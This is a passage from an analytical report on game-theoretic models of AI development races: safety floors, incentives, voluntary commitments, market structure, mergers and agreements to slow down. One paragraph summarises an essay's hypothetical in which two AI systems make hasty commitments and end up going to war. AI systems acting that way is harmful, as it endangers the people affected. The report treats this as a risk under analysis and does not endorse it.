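| **Team is unsafe** | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

The factor *s* appears because an unsafe team gets its prize in fewer rounds, which raises its average per round. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, that is, when

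*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safe play spreads is another matter. In a large population, it spreads more easily than unsafe play if it earns more against an even mixture of the two. Adding up the rows, that requires 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At *s* = 1.5 these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, all teams would be better off if all were safe, yet the population is mostly unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and in a short race they see a need for regulation only within it.

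Under the same payoffs, a team in the zone whose rival is safe has no reason to switch to unsafe play if 1/2 ≥ (1 − *p*)*s*, which at *s* = 1.5 means a disaster risk *p* of at least 0.67. A team whose rival is unsafe does better by being unsafe too, unless disaster is almost certain.

| Risk of disaster (*s* = 1.5) | Better for both teams | Equilibria | What spreads by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
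| below 0.33 | both unsafe | both unsafe | unsafe play |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | both safe | both unsafe | unsafe play |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | both safe | both safe, or both unsafe | unsafe play |
| above 0.78 | both safe | both safe, or both unsafe | safe play |

Most of the dilemma zone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, where assuring a team that its rival is safe does not make it take precautions. The top of the zone lies in the coexistence region, where a race would be driven by fear of missing out. At a risk of 0.7, a team must be about 82 per cent sure that its rival is safe before it will take precautions itself. At 0.78, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure, which is why copying favours safe play at that risk and above.

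A safety floor works only if its penalty is large relative to the prize. Suppose an unsafe team has a 0.5 risk of disaster and pays a penalty whether or not one occurs. Joint safety becomes an equilibrium when the penalty reaches 17 per cent of the prize. Above 21 per cent, safe play spreads by copying, and above 25 per cent it is the best response even to an unsafe rival. The loss from being found out is much smaller. Even if an unsafe team lost all its market income, it would be only about 160 worse off in a race for a prize of 10,000. The chance of being found out therefore does not appear in either threshold, and a fine set as a share of current sales would probably fail for the same reason.

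More teams widen the zone. With *N* teams, the lower threshold stays the same but the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five teams and *s* = 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, and a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

### Rules outside the zone

Above the dilemma zone, teams learn to be safe without a rule, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that some encouragement could help them learn faster. Below the zone, a rule does harm in the model. At a risk of 0.1, teams that are all unsafe earn 35 per cent more than teams that are all safe, because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the occasional disaster. A safety floor would remove this gain, which the group calls over-regulation.

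That conclusion depends on treating a prize as worth one and a half times as much if it arrives in two thirds of the time. If the only benefit of arriving sooner were beating a rival, joint safety would be better for the teams at any risk above zero, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67.

It also counts only what happens to the teams. Suppose a disaster does damage to the rest of the world equal to *h* times the prize. Joint safety is then better for everyone taken together when *p* exceeds (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). At *s* = 1.5, the lower end of the zone falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if this damage equals the prize, and to 0.03 if it is nine times as large. The upper end stays at 0.78, because the teams do not bear this damage. A risk of 10 per cent, which Amodei and Musk have given as a minimum, would fall below the dilemma zone in the original model but well inside it if outsiders stood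 to lose nine times the prize. Han and colleagues did examine disasters that also strike the rival team, and the thresholds for a short race did not change. But in their model, a safe team that has lost a short race has almost nothing left to lose, unlike people in a real catastrophe.

### Long races

In a long race, the prize adds little to a team's income. Nearly all of it comes from the market, so being found out hurts more than in a short race, while extra speed only raises the team's market share from 50 to 60 per cent. Retaliation by a conditionally safe rival also becomes an effective deterrent. In a short race, an unsafe team gains a lead in the first round and the rival never catches up. In a race of a million rounds, that lead is worth almost nothing, and the unsafe team faces an unsafe rival from then on.

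Teams can become too cautious for their own good. Suppose an unsafe team has a 60 per cent chance of being found out in each round. Two safe teams each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe teams each earn 1.28 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. Unsafe teams therefore earn more when the risk is below 0.22, yet safe play spreads at every level of risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in this situation should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

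Their case is weaker without any monitoring. Joint safety is then better for the teams when the risk is above 0.5, but conditionally safe play already spreads when it is above 0.25. The gap comes from an oddity in the payoffs, which let a conditionally safe team that has switched to unsafe play earn what an unsafe team earns without ever having a disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 0.5.

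Whether a race counts as short or long depends on the size of the prize relative to income along the way, not just on how long it lasts. A company that cares mainly about the prize is in a short race. A company with large current sales and modest hopes for the prize is in a long race even if it expects to finish soon, and monitoring its products may be enough to keep it careful.

### Punishing unsafe teams and rewarding safe ones

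Speed decides a short race, so the group next studied measures that change developers' speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added two strategies to the short race, again with *s* = 1.5. A punisher is always safe and slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round. A rewarder is also always safe and speeds up a rival that was safe. Both lose some of their own speed by doing this. Punishment could mean reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and reward could mean sharing knowledge or staff.

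Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Punishers spread more easily than unsafe teams when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*), where *r* is the number of rounds the unsafe team needs to win after any punishment. (The printed formula multiplies *W* by *r*, but its derivation divides *W* by *r*.) Without punishment, the unsafe team needs 67 rounds and the threshold is 0.78. If punishment reduces both speeds by 1.0, the punisher stops and the unsafe team needs 198 rounds, which lowers the threshold to about 0.60. If it reduces them by 1.5 or more, neither team ever finishes, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

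Punishment leads to over-regulation when it slows the punisher only a little and its rival a lot. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1.0 off its rival's, it moves at 0.7 while the rival moves at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race outright. Punishers can then take over even when the risk is so low that all the teams would do better developing unsafely.

Rewards do not have this side effect. Rewarders are always rare, because safe teams that don't give rewards accept their help and give none in return. But rewarders beat unsafe teams often enough to bring safe play back. Safe teams that don't give rewards then replace them, and unsafe teams eventually return. Inside the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. The exception is a reward that slows the rewarder considerably but speeds up the rival much more, such as one that lowers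 the rewarder's speed by 1.5 and raises the rival's by 3.0. Han and colleagues suggest using rewards while the risk is unknown, and penalties once it is known to be high.

That advice has a drawback for AI, because the reward makes safe teams faster. In the model, a safe team never has a disaster, however fast it moves. A real developer that receives more computing power or staff for good conduct may advance faster than its safety work can keep up, and the reward would then add to the problem it was meant to solve.

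### Promises that a developer may refuse

A regulator that doesn't know the risk can't tell whether a safety floor would help or harm. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed letting the teams reveal the risk through their choices. Before the race, each team may offer to sign a safety promise, which binds only if both sign. A team that signs and then skips precautions loses speed as a punishment, while a team that refuses to sign may skip them without penalty.

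The model has five strategies. Teams can sign the promise, keep it and punish cheats; sign and keep it but leave the punishing to others; sign and cheat; refuse to sign but act safely anyway; or refuse and act unsafely. Teams that sign in good faith act unsafely whenever their rival refuses to sign.

The scheme works because of this last rule. In the original race, an unsafe team could earn (1 − *p*)*s* by beating a safe one. Now a team that refuses to sign meets an unsafe rival and gets only half of that, while two teams that sign get 1/2 each. Leaving aside the cost of signing, signing in good faith beats refusing when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Joint safety becomes better for the teams at the same point, so the gap between the two thresholds closes. At lower risks, teams do better by refusing, and nobody punishes them for it.

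The results broadly support this. Unsafe teams that refuse to sign dominate at low risk, signatories that punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and teams that are safe without signing dominate at high risk. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results. Reducing a cheat's speed by 0.5 instead of 1.0 improves safety less in the dilemma zone.

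Han and colleagues argue that their scheme needs less new law than a windfall clause because ordinary contracts could enforce it. But someone still has to detect breaches, and the model assumes that the other team does so after one round. Letting teams refuse to sign is also harmless only if the developers bear the risk themselves. If the damage to outsiders is nine times the prize, safety is better for society as a whole at any risk above 0.03, but the teams would still refuse to sign at risks below 0.33. Only a minimum safety standard that applies without the teams' consent could cover the risks between those two levels.

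### Developers of unequal influence

All these models let any player meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts up to 1,024 players on networks, where each player races against and copies only its neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks where a few hubs have very many links and most players have few, unsafe play became much rarer in the dilemma zone of a short race, though some regulation was still needed.

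The researchers then forced some players to be safe permanently, starting with the best connected (the hubs). At a risk of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play in the rest of the population. At a risk of 0.1, where everyone earns more by playing unsafely, most of the others continued to do so. A regulator that is unsure of the risk could therefore concentrate on the most influential developers and do little damage if the risk turned out to be low. This approach is riskier in long races, where a single permanently safe player in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, usually made everyone safe, even when the players would have earned more by taking risks.

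Hubs have this influence because they earn from many races at once, which makes other players more likely to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit disappeared. The finding also seems unlikely to apply to the most advanced AI, where a few companies all compete directly with one another. That network has no periphery to influence and is much closer to the original model. The finding may apply to the many smaller developers who take their standards from those companies.

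### Regulators, users and journalists as players

The models so far assume that the rules are enforced. In the model used in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), regulators decide whether to enforce safety rules, developers decide whether to comply, and users decide whether to adopt AI systems. Complying lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 and being caught breaking the rules lowers it by 1.5, so a developer complies if it expects enforcement. A regulator gains 4 when users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales, and loses either 0.5 or 5 by enforcing the rules. It may also get a bonus for catching an unsafe developer.

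If users adopt AI regardless, the regulator receives its payoff of 4 even if it enforces nothing. The bonus for catching violators cannot sustain enforcement, because there are no violators once all developers comply. Enforcement then lapses and developers stop complying. In the theoretical version, users usually ended up trusting AI while developers and regulators both shirked. Agents built on language models behaved differently and were generally less trusting. If users instead adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, a regulator that shirks loses the 4. Enforcement is then worthwhile if it reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5, but not if it reduces it by 5.

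Users need some way to learn what regulators and developers are doing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can pay to investigate. With reliable reporting on developers, users avoided unsafe products, developers became safe, and regulators were no longer needed. With reliable reporting on regulators, all three groups usually cooperated, except when enforcement cost 5 and unsafe AI still had some benefit for users. Commentators who guess instead of investigating are wrong with some probability. Investigating is worthwhile for them only if that probability, multiplied by the reputation lost through an error, exceeds the cost of the investigation. When reputation counted for little, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

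Complete trust is risky in a repeated relationship too. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), companies can shift growing risks onto users who stop checking, so checking has to be easy enough for users to keep doing it. Related work includes *Both eyes open* (2023), on private regulators, and *A combined approach of evolutionary game and system dynamics*, on privacy. In the privacy model, a generative-AI company protects its users' privacy once fines pass a threshold. A moderate subsidy also works, but a very large one makes both the company's and the government's choices fluctuate.

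None of the models with users and regulators includes a prize for finishing first. Users who refuse to adopt a product deprive its developer of market income, a loss that is decisive in a long race but nearly irrelevant in a short one. A developer racing towards a system it values far more than its current products could ignore those users.

### How well copying describes AI companies

Evolutionary models assume that players imitate successful strategies, but a few large companies with lawyers, forecasters and detailed knowledge of one another probably do not behave this way. A company also has to see how races end before it can copy a successful strategy, and the race to build the first extremely capable AI may happen only once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a fitted evolutionary model matched the direction of the effect of risk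 on human players, but those players were not companies.

The objection weakens some of the results more than others. Between risks of 0.33 and 0.67, at *s* = 1.5, unsafe play is the better choice whatever the rival does, so well-informed companies would choose it without copying anyone, and a floor is still needed there. Above 0.67 the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, and copying is only one theory of how expectations form, so the claim that no rule is needed above 0.78 is the least secure. At a risk of 0.9, a company would race only if it were more than 82 per cent sure that its rival was unsafe, but companies that have watched each other neglect safety for years might well be that sure. A rule could still help them get out of a race that none of them wants.

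The models also assume that the risk and the gain in speed are known. In practice, neither a regulator nor a developer knows *p*, and Han and colleagues note that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is in wide use. By then it may be too late to change course. If disaster could come before the evidence does, a mistaken safety floor that costs developers some profit is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to leave them alone.

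### Rivals outside the rules

A minimum safety requirement that covers only some developers can make matters worse even within one country. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, both making deliberate choices instead of copying others. In this model, poorly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety because the first company relies on the safety work that the law requires of the second. Better-designed rules can make the system safer and both companies better off.

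When a competitor is outside the regulator's jurisdiction, the effect depends on which game the developers are in. Suppose a floor binds only one of the two teams in the short race at *s* = 1.5. At a risk of 0.5, the team outside the jurisdiction earns 0.75 by being unsafe and 0.5 by being safe, so it skips precautions and wins when the regulated team has completed only two thirds of the work. The winning system is as dangerous as it would have been without the floor, and the prize goes abroad. One fewer team skips precautions, but this reduces the danger only if the losing team's system could also have caused a disaster.

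At a risk of 0.7, the same floor leads both teams to be safe. The outsider earns 0.45 by being unsafe and 0.5 by being safe, and because of the floor it has good reason to expect its rival to be safe. A rule in one country can thus end a fear-of-missing-out race in two countries, provided that the outsider believes the rule is enforced. This becomes harder as more teams share the prize. With four teams under the floor and one outside, the outsider chooses safety only if the risk exceeds 0.87, because it would be giving up the whole prize for a fifth of it.

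A government could also try to slow the outsider down, for instance by withholding computer chips. In the model this helps if the slowdown depends on the outsider's conduct, as it does when punishers impose it. Cutting the outsider's unsafe speed from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the risk above which it prefers to take precautions from 0.67 to about 0.55. A blanket embargo can instead make the outsider less safe. If the embargo slows it by a fifth regardless of its conduct, to 0.8 with precautions and 1.2 without, the outsider can win only by cutting corners. It then does so even at a risk of 0.7, where the floor alone would have led it to take precautions.

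## Models of market structure: fewer competitors, resource limits and one firm's promise to go slower

Windfall clauses, fines and safety floors change what a developer gains by racing. A government can also change how many developers there are and what resources they have, for instance by encouraging mergers, limiting access to chips or starting its own project. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines these measures in a model where each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety work, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

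Their central result is that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger part of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster once it arrives.

### Why more firms do less safety work

A simpler model with made-up numbers has the same properties and is easier to follow. Suppose *N* firms split a fixed amount of computing power equally, and each puts a fraction *x* of its portion into speed and the rest into safety. AGI would arrive after one year on average if every firm put everything into speed, so it takes 1/*x* years on average if every firm chooses the same *x*. The first firm to reach AGI causes a disaster with probability equal to its own *x*. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a disaster gives every firm −1. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

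In equilibrium, each firm's share is the best response to the same share chosen by all the others. That share solves

(3*N* − 1)*x*² − (*N* − 1 − 4δ)*x* − δ = 0,

where δ is the discount rate divided by a firm's budget. With the budgets above, δ is 0.1*N*, and halving every budget doubles it.

| Firms | Share for speed, and chance of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Chance of disaster if budgets halve | Chance of disaster if budgets double |
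|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 0.71 | 17.4% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 0.17 | 22.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 years | −0.13 | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 3.4 years | −0.22 | 28.0% | 29.9% |

A firm with no rivals hurries only because it is impatient. With two firms, a 1 per cent increase in one firm's speed raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 per cent. With five firms, the same increase raises it by 0.8 per cent, because the firm's own effort is a smaller share of the total. In both cases the extra speed adds the same danger if the firm wins, so firms with more rivals give up more safety.

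### Racing for something of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though they expect it to leave them worse off. In the simple model, AGI's arrival is worth (1 − *x*)/*N* − *x* to a firm that does not yet know who will win, because the firm has only one chance in *N* of getting the prize but suffers the full harm of a disaster. This value reaches zero at three firms. If *D* is the harm a disaster does to a firm and *W* is the value of a safe win, the critical number is 2 + *W*/*D*, so firms that consider a disaster much worse than winning is good expect to be worse off even when only three compete.

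A firm may keep racing even when it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose more by quitting. With five firms racing, each expects to lose 0.09 in today's terms. A firm that quits while the other four continue expects to lose 0.19, because it can no longer win but could still suffer a disaster. Dziuda gives this reason in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

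The cost of a disaster does not affect this decision. If every system is equally dangerous, a firm faces the same chance of disaster whether it or a rival wins, so the cost cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI, and concludes that a larger catastrophe does not deter the racers. In the simple model, a costlier disaster still makes firms spend more on safety, because each can make its own system less dangerous.

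Dziuda's explanation is that firms race because other firms are racing. In the simple model this is a prisoner's dilemma, though it sounds like a fear-of-missing-out race. If all five firms gave up, each would get 0 instead of losing 0.09. But a firm that was sure the other four had given up would build AGI alone, carefully and slowly, and expect to gain 0.17. Fear of missing out would drive the race only if a firm building AGI alone would also expect to lose.

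### Limits on computing power

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer. The last two columns of the table show the same pattern.

This is because firms with larger budgets finish sooner, so delay matters less to them. Below the critical number, firms want AGI to arrive and neglect safety partly to avoid waiting, so a larger budget lets them be more careful. Above the critical number, firms hold back to put off a bad outcome. If AGI is coming soon anyway, a firm that slows down can postpone it by very little, so it may as well try to win.

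A general limit on computing power therefore raises the risk of disaster when there are few firms. Halving the budgets of two firms raises the chance of disaster from 22.1 to 22.9 per cent, while halving the budgets of five lowers it from 27.3 to 26.7 per cent. The limit has a much larger effect on timing, increasing the average wait from 4.5 to 8.7 years with two firms and from 3.7 to 7.5 years with five. The simple model does not include any benefit from this delay. If researchers outside the firms used the extra time to make AI safer, the limit could be well worth having even where it makes each firm a little less careful.

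Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. In the simple model, doubling two firms' budgets lowers the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point but shortens the time to AGI from 4.5 years to 2.3. Such support would not be worthwhile unless firms had to spend it on safety.

In Naudé and Dimitri's *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), teams pay for their research whether or not they win, and only the most competitive take part. A subsidy may therefore also bring new firms into the race, and a limit on chips may remove the weaker ones.

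Even a requirement to do more safety work may not slow firms down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the main scenario, three labs put 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

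If every lab has to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, the labs raise capability research to 75 per cent by taking computing power from their customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. If a common rule also sets the share for capability research at the level that is best for the labs as a group, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Adding a limit on capability research therefore reduces the risk far more than a safety requirement that leaves labs free to choose their speed.

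### Mergers

Merging five firms into two lowers the chance of disaster from 27 to 22 per cent in the simple model, and makes a much larger difference in Gan's model.

| Racing labs (Gan) | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

These results assume that the number of labs doesn't affect how dangerous the industry is at a given speed. If each additional lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but Gan still finds that total risk rises as the number of labs increases from one to five.

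Polborn had reached the opposite conclusion a year before the joint paper, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, each player chooses how far to push the technology. Pushing further improves a player's chance of winning, but the player that pushes furthest determines the risk for everyone. Two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful, provided that the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe.

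The difference comes from whose system creates the danger. In the simple model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a reckless firm with many rivals usually loses and causes no harm. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others adds to the danger whether it wins or not. With more rivals, a small improvement is also less likely to decide who wins, so the player takes the same extra risk for a smaller benefit.

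If the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and doubling a system's strength multiplies its odds against any one rival by eight, the chance of catastrophe in Polborn's best equilibrium is about 6.7 per cent with two developers and 4.5 per cent with five. Merging five developers into two would therefore raise the risk, though a single developer would take no risk at all. In both models, one developer is safer than two, so their results differ mainly on mergers that leave some competition, which are also the most likely ones.

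Mergers may also make the remaining systems more alike. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release an AI product immediately or test it first. A damaging race is more likely when the first firm to release gains a large advantage, and when the two technologies have similar risks. Similar risks matter because releasing first is most profitable when both products turn out to be safe and the firms split the market. Two firms that remain after a merger could therefore have a stronger reason to rush if they use the same underlying methods than if they use different ones.

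### A cautious public project

According to the Harris School's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government project that puts safety before speed can improve outcomes, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful. In their paper, this benefit occurs only in some environments, and the simple model suggests which ones.

Suppose a government replaces one of three private firms with a project of the same size that puts only 10 per cent of its resources into speed. The two remaining firms each reduce the share they put into speed from 25 to 23 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 to 21 per cent.

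Suppose there are two private firms and the government adds a third project with new computing power. If the project puts 10 per cent into speed, it lowers the overall chance of disaster from 22.1 to 20.7 per cent, because it sometimes wins and its system is safer. But it also brings AGI about a year closer, and the private firms raise their own speed share to 23 per cent. If the project puts 20 per cent into speed, the overall chance of disaster rises to 23 per cent, because the project is still more careful than the private firms, but not by enough to make up for the pressure it puts on them.

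A new project makes private firms more careful if there are more firms than the critical number and the project is cautious enough. Those firms expect to lose from the race anyway, and would rather lose to a safe project than to a reckless company. A government under pressure to beat a foreign rival may find it hard to keep its own project that cautious.

### One firm's promise to go slower

A single firm might also try to slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer development, because rivals respond by slowing down too. Economists call two firms' speeds strategic complements if one firm does better by slowing down when the other slows, and strategic substitutes if it does better by speeding up.

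| Promised share for speed | Rival's share | Chance of disaster | Payoff of the firm that promises | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise (22%) | 22% | 22% | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 19% | 21% | 20% | 0.119 | 0.143 |
| 10% | 19% | 16% | 0.085 | 0.220 |

If one firm promises to go slightly slower, both firms benefit, but its rival benefits much more. If it promises to slow down enough to make AGI considerably safer, it ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to promise first.

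The promise also has to be binding. Once the rival has slowed to 21 per cent, a firm that promised 19 per cent would do best to return to about 22 per cent. If the rival foresees this, it has no reason to slow down.

In Gan's model, rivals may respond in the opposite way. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps some value, and the market leader also receives a prize. When one lab slows slightly, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down too. But with three or more labs, a rival whose chance of winning moves closer to 50% also gains more from each month it saves, which gives it a reason to speed up.

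Gan finds that when all *N* labs are nearly equal, the rivals slow down if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps anyway. With two labs, any prize is enough, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four and 15 times with five. One firm's promise is therefore least likely to slow its rivals in a crowded market, which is also the most dangerous kind in most of these models.

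Large promises can slow rivals even at the boundary. In Gan's main scenario, one of three labs cuts capability research from 50 per cent of its computing power to almost nothing. The other two reduce theirs to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

A firm's response to a rival's promise to wait can also depend on the quality of safety testing. When testing before release teaches a firm more than watching a rival's product in use, Choi and colleagues find that a rival's release makes the firm more eager to release its own. The rival's promise to wait then removes some of that pressure. When testing is poor, the firm may prefer to let the rival go first and learn from the results. If the rival has promised to wait, the firm loses that option and may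 release its own product sooner.

### The rush to commit

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its own options, because its opponent then has to adapt. This applies to threats and demands as much as to promises of restraint. If speeds are strategic substitutes, a firm gains by committing to go fast rather than slow, for instance by signing data-centre contracts it cannot cancel.

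Suppose that in the report's first example, without fines or concern about the rival's payoff, each developer got −3 instead of 2 if both raced. If one developer raced, the other would then do better to pace and get 0. The first to commit to racing therefore gets 5, so each wants to commit first. If both commit at once, each gets −3. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after two drivers who head towards each other to see who swerves.

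*The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about advanced AI systems that choose purely by expected consequences, generalizes this danger. Such systems do better if they commit before others do, so they may commit before thinking enough about the situation. In the essay's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullying but differ slightly on which demands are unfair. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully and they go to war. The essay presents its claims as tentative and acknowledges that in ordinary life, concern for reputation usually keeps people from behaving this way.

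The argument does not apply directly to promises of restraint. When speeds are complements, the firm that waits gains more than the firm that promises, so the likely problem is that no firm commits. But a firm that does promise early faces a version of the essay's problem, because it must set its terms before it knows how dangerous the technology will be. A fixed speed limit may prove too strict or too loose. A limit that depends on measured risk would adapt better, but rivals would find it harder to check and therefore to rely on.

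### Incumbents and concentrated power

The most serious objection to consolidation is that it protects the leading companies and gives them too much power. Fewer competitors usually mean higher prices, and a company with exclusive control of AGI might dominate its customers and even its government. Incumbents also have a selfish reason to exaggerate the dangers of competition. But Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may also favour industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A leading company's support for a rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule serves the public interest or is a trick to keep rivals out.

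These models include only the firms' payoffs, so they leave out the harm that concentrated power does to everyone else. In the simple model, merging five firms into two lowers the chance of disaster by about five percentage points. If lasting domination by one company would be as bad as a disaster, the merger does more harm than good once it raises the chance of domination by more than five points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a merger would change either risk.

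The best reply is that regulators can later correct high prices or break up a company, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. A government could also consolidate only the most dangerous research, under public control, and leave many companies free to sell products based on it. Both points address the worry about prices better than the worry about power. A company or government that controlled a system far more capable than any other might resist later attempts to break its control, so concentrating power could also be a permanent mistake.

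In Gan's model, a common rule slows labs down without removing any of them. Three labs under a rule that maximizes their joint payoff have a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 53 per cent for two labs that race. The rule lengthens the dangerous period from 18 to 69 months, which governments may not accept. If the rule can delay completion by no more than 12 months, the risk with three labs is 47 per cent, which is still lower than if they merged into two and raced.

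Gan also considers the opposite of consolidation, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research speeds up the others and adds to a danger they all share. The labs therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule. If labs delayed publication or kept some research private, part of the race would return. The published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who wanted to use them to do harm, but the model includes neither group.

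## Agreements between developers to slow down together

In Gan's model, a common rule slows three labs far more than one lab's promise does, but somebody has to impose the rule. The companies might instead agree among themselves to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. Berkowitz reported an endorsement of a slower pace in September, but it does not show whether the companies would keep to one that nobody enforces.

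Gan concludes that each of the three labs in the model would break a voluntary pledge to slow down. At the pace that is best for the labs together, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by only 0.0025. A lab that decides for itself accepts another month only if the reduction is at least 0.083, mostly because a head start improves its chance of winning the prize. But the labs choose their research effort once, for the whole period, so none of them can respond if another breaks the pledge.

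*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In this model, an agreement to slow down can hold without an enforcer if the danger is great enough.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

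A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow with its distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm pauses, its systems that are already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up. Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has paused can resume whenever it likes.

Before a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

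exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β and both are positive. α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. (β had a different meaning in the score contest.) When both firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β.

The example below uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. Firms discount the future at a rate *r* of 3, as in most of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Only the ratios between these rates matter. If the unit of time is ten years, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 10 per cent, and the firm discounts the future at a steep 30 per cent.

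### Where the boundaries lie

A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* + λ − *k*) to a firm that faces hazard λ. When *r* = 3, α − β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the values of pacing and racing are as follows. If two firms pace, they stay on the threshold at speed *g* and face no hazard. Their profits grow at *g*(α − β), so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each. If they race from the threshold, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. With a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.345, to each.

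In general, pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth the two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is lower than this extra growth, no agreement to pace can last, because either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing alone. The firm racing alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, but it loses less profit to its slower rival.

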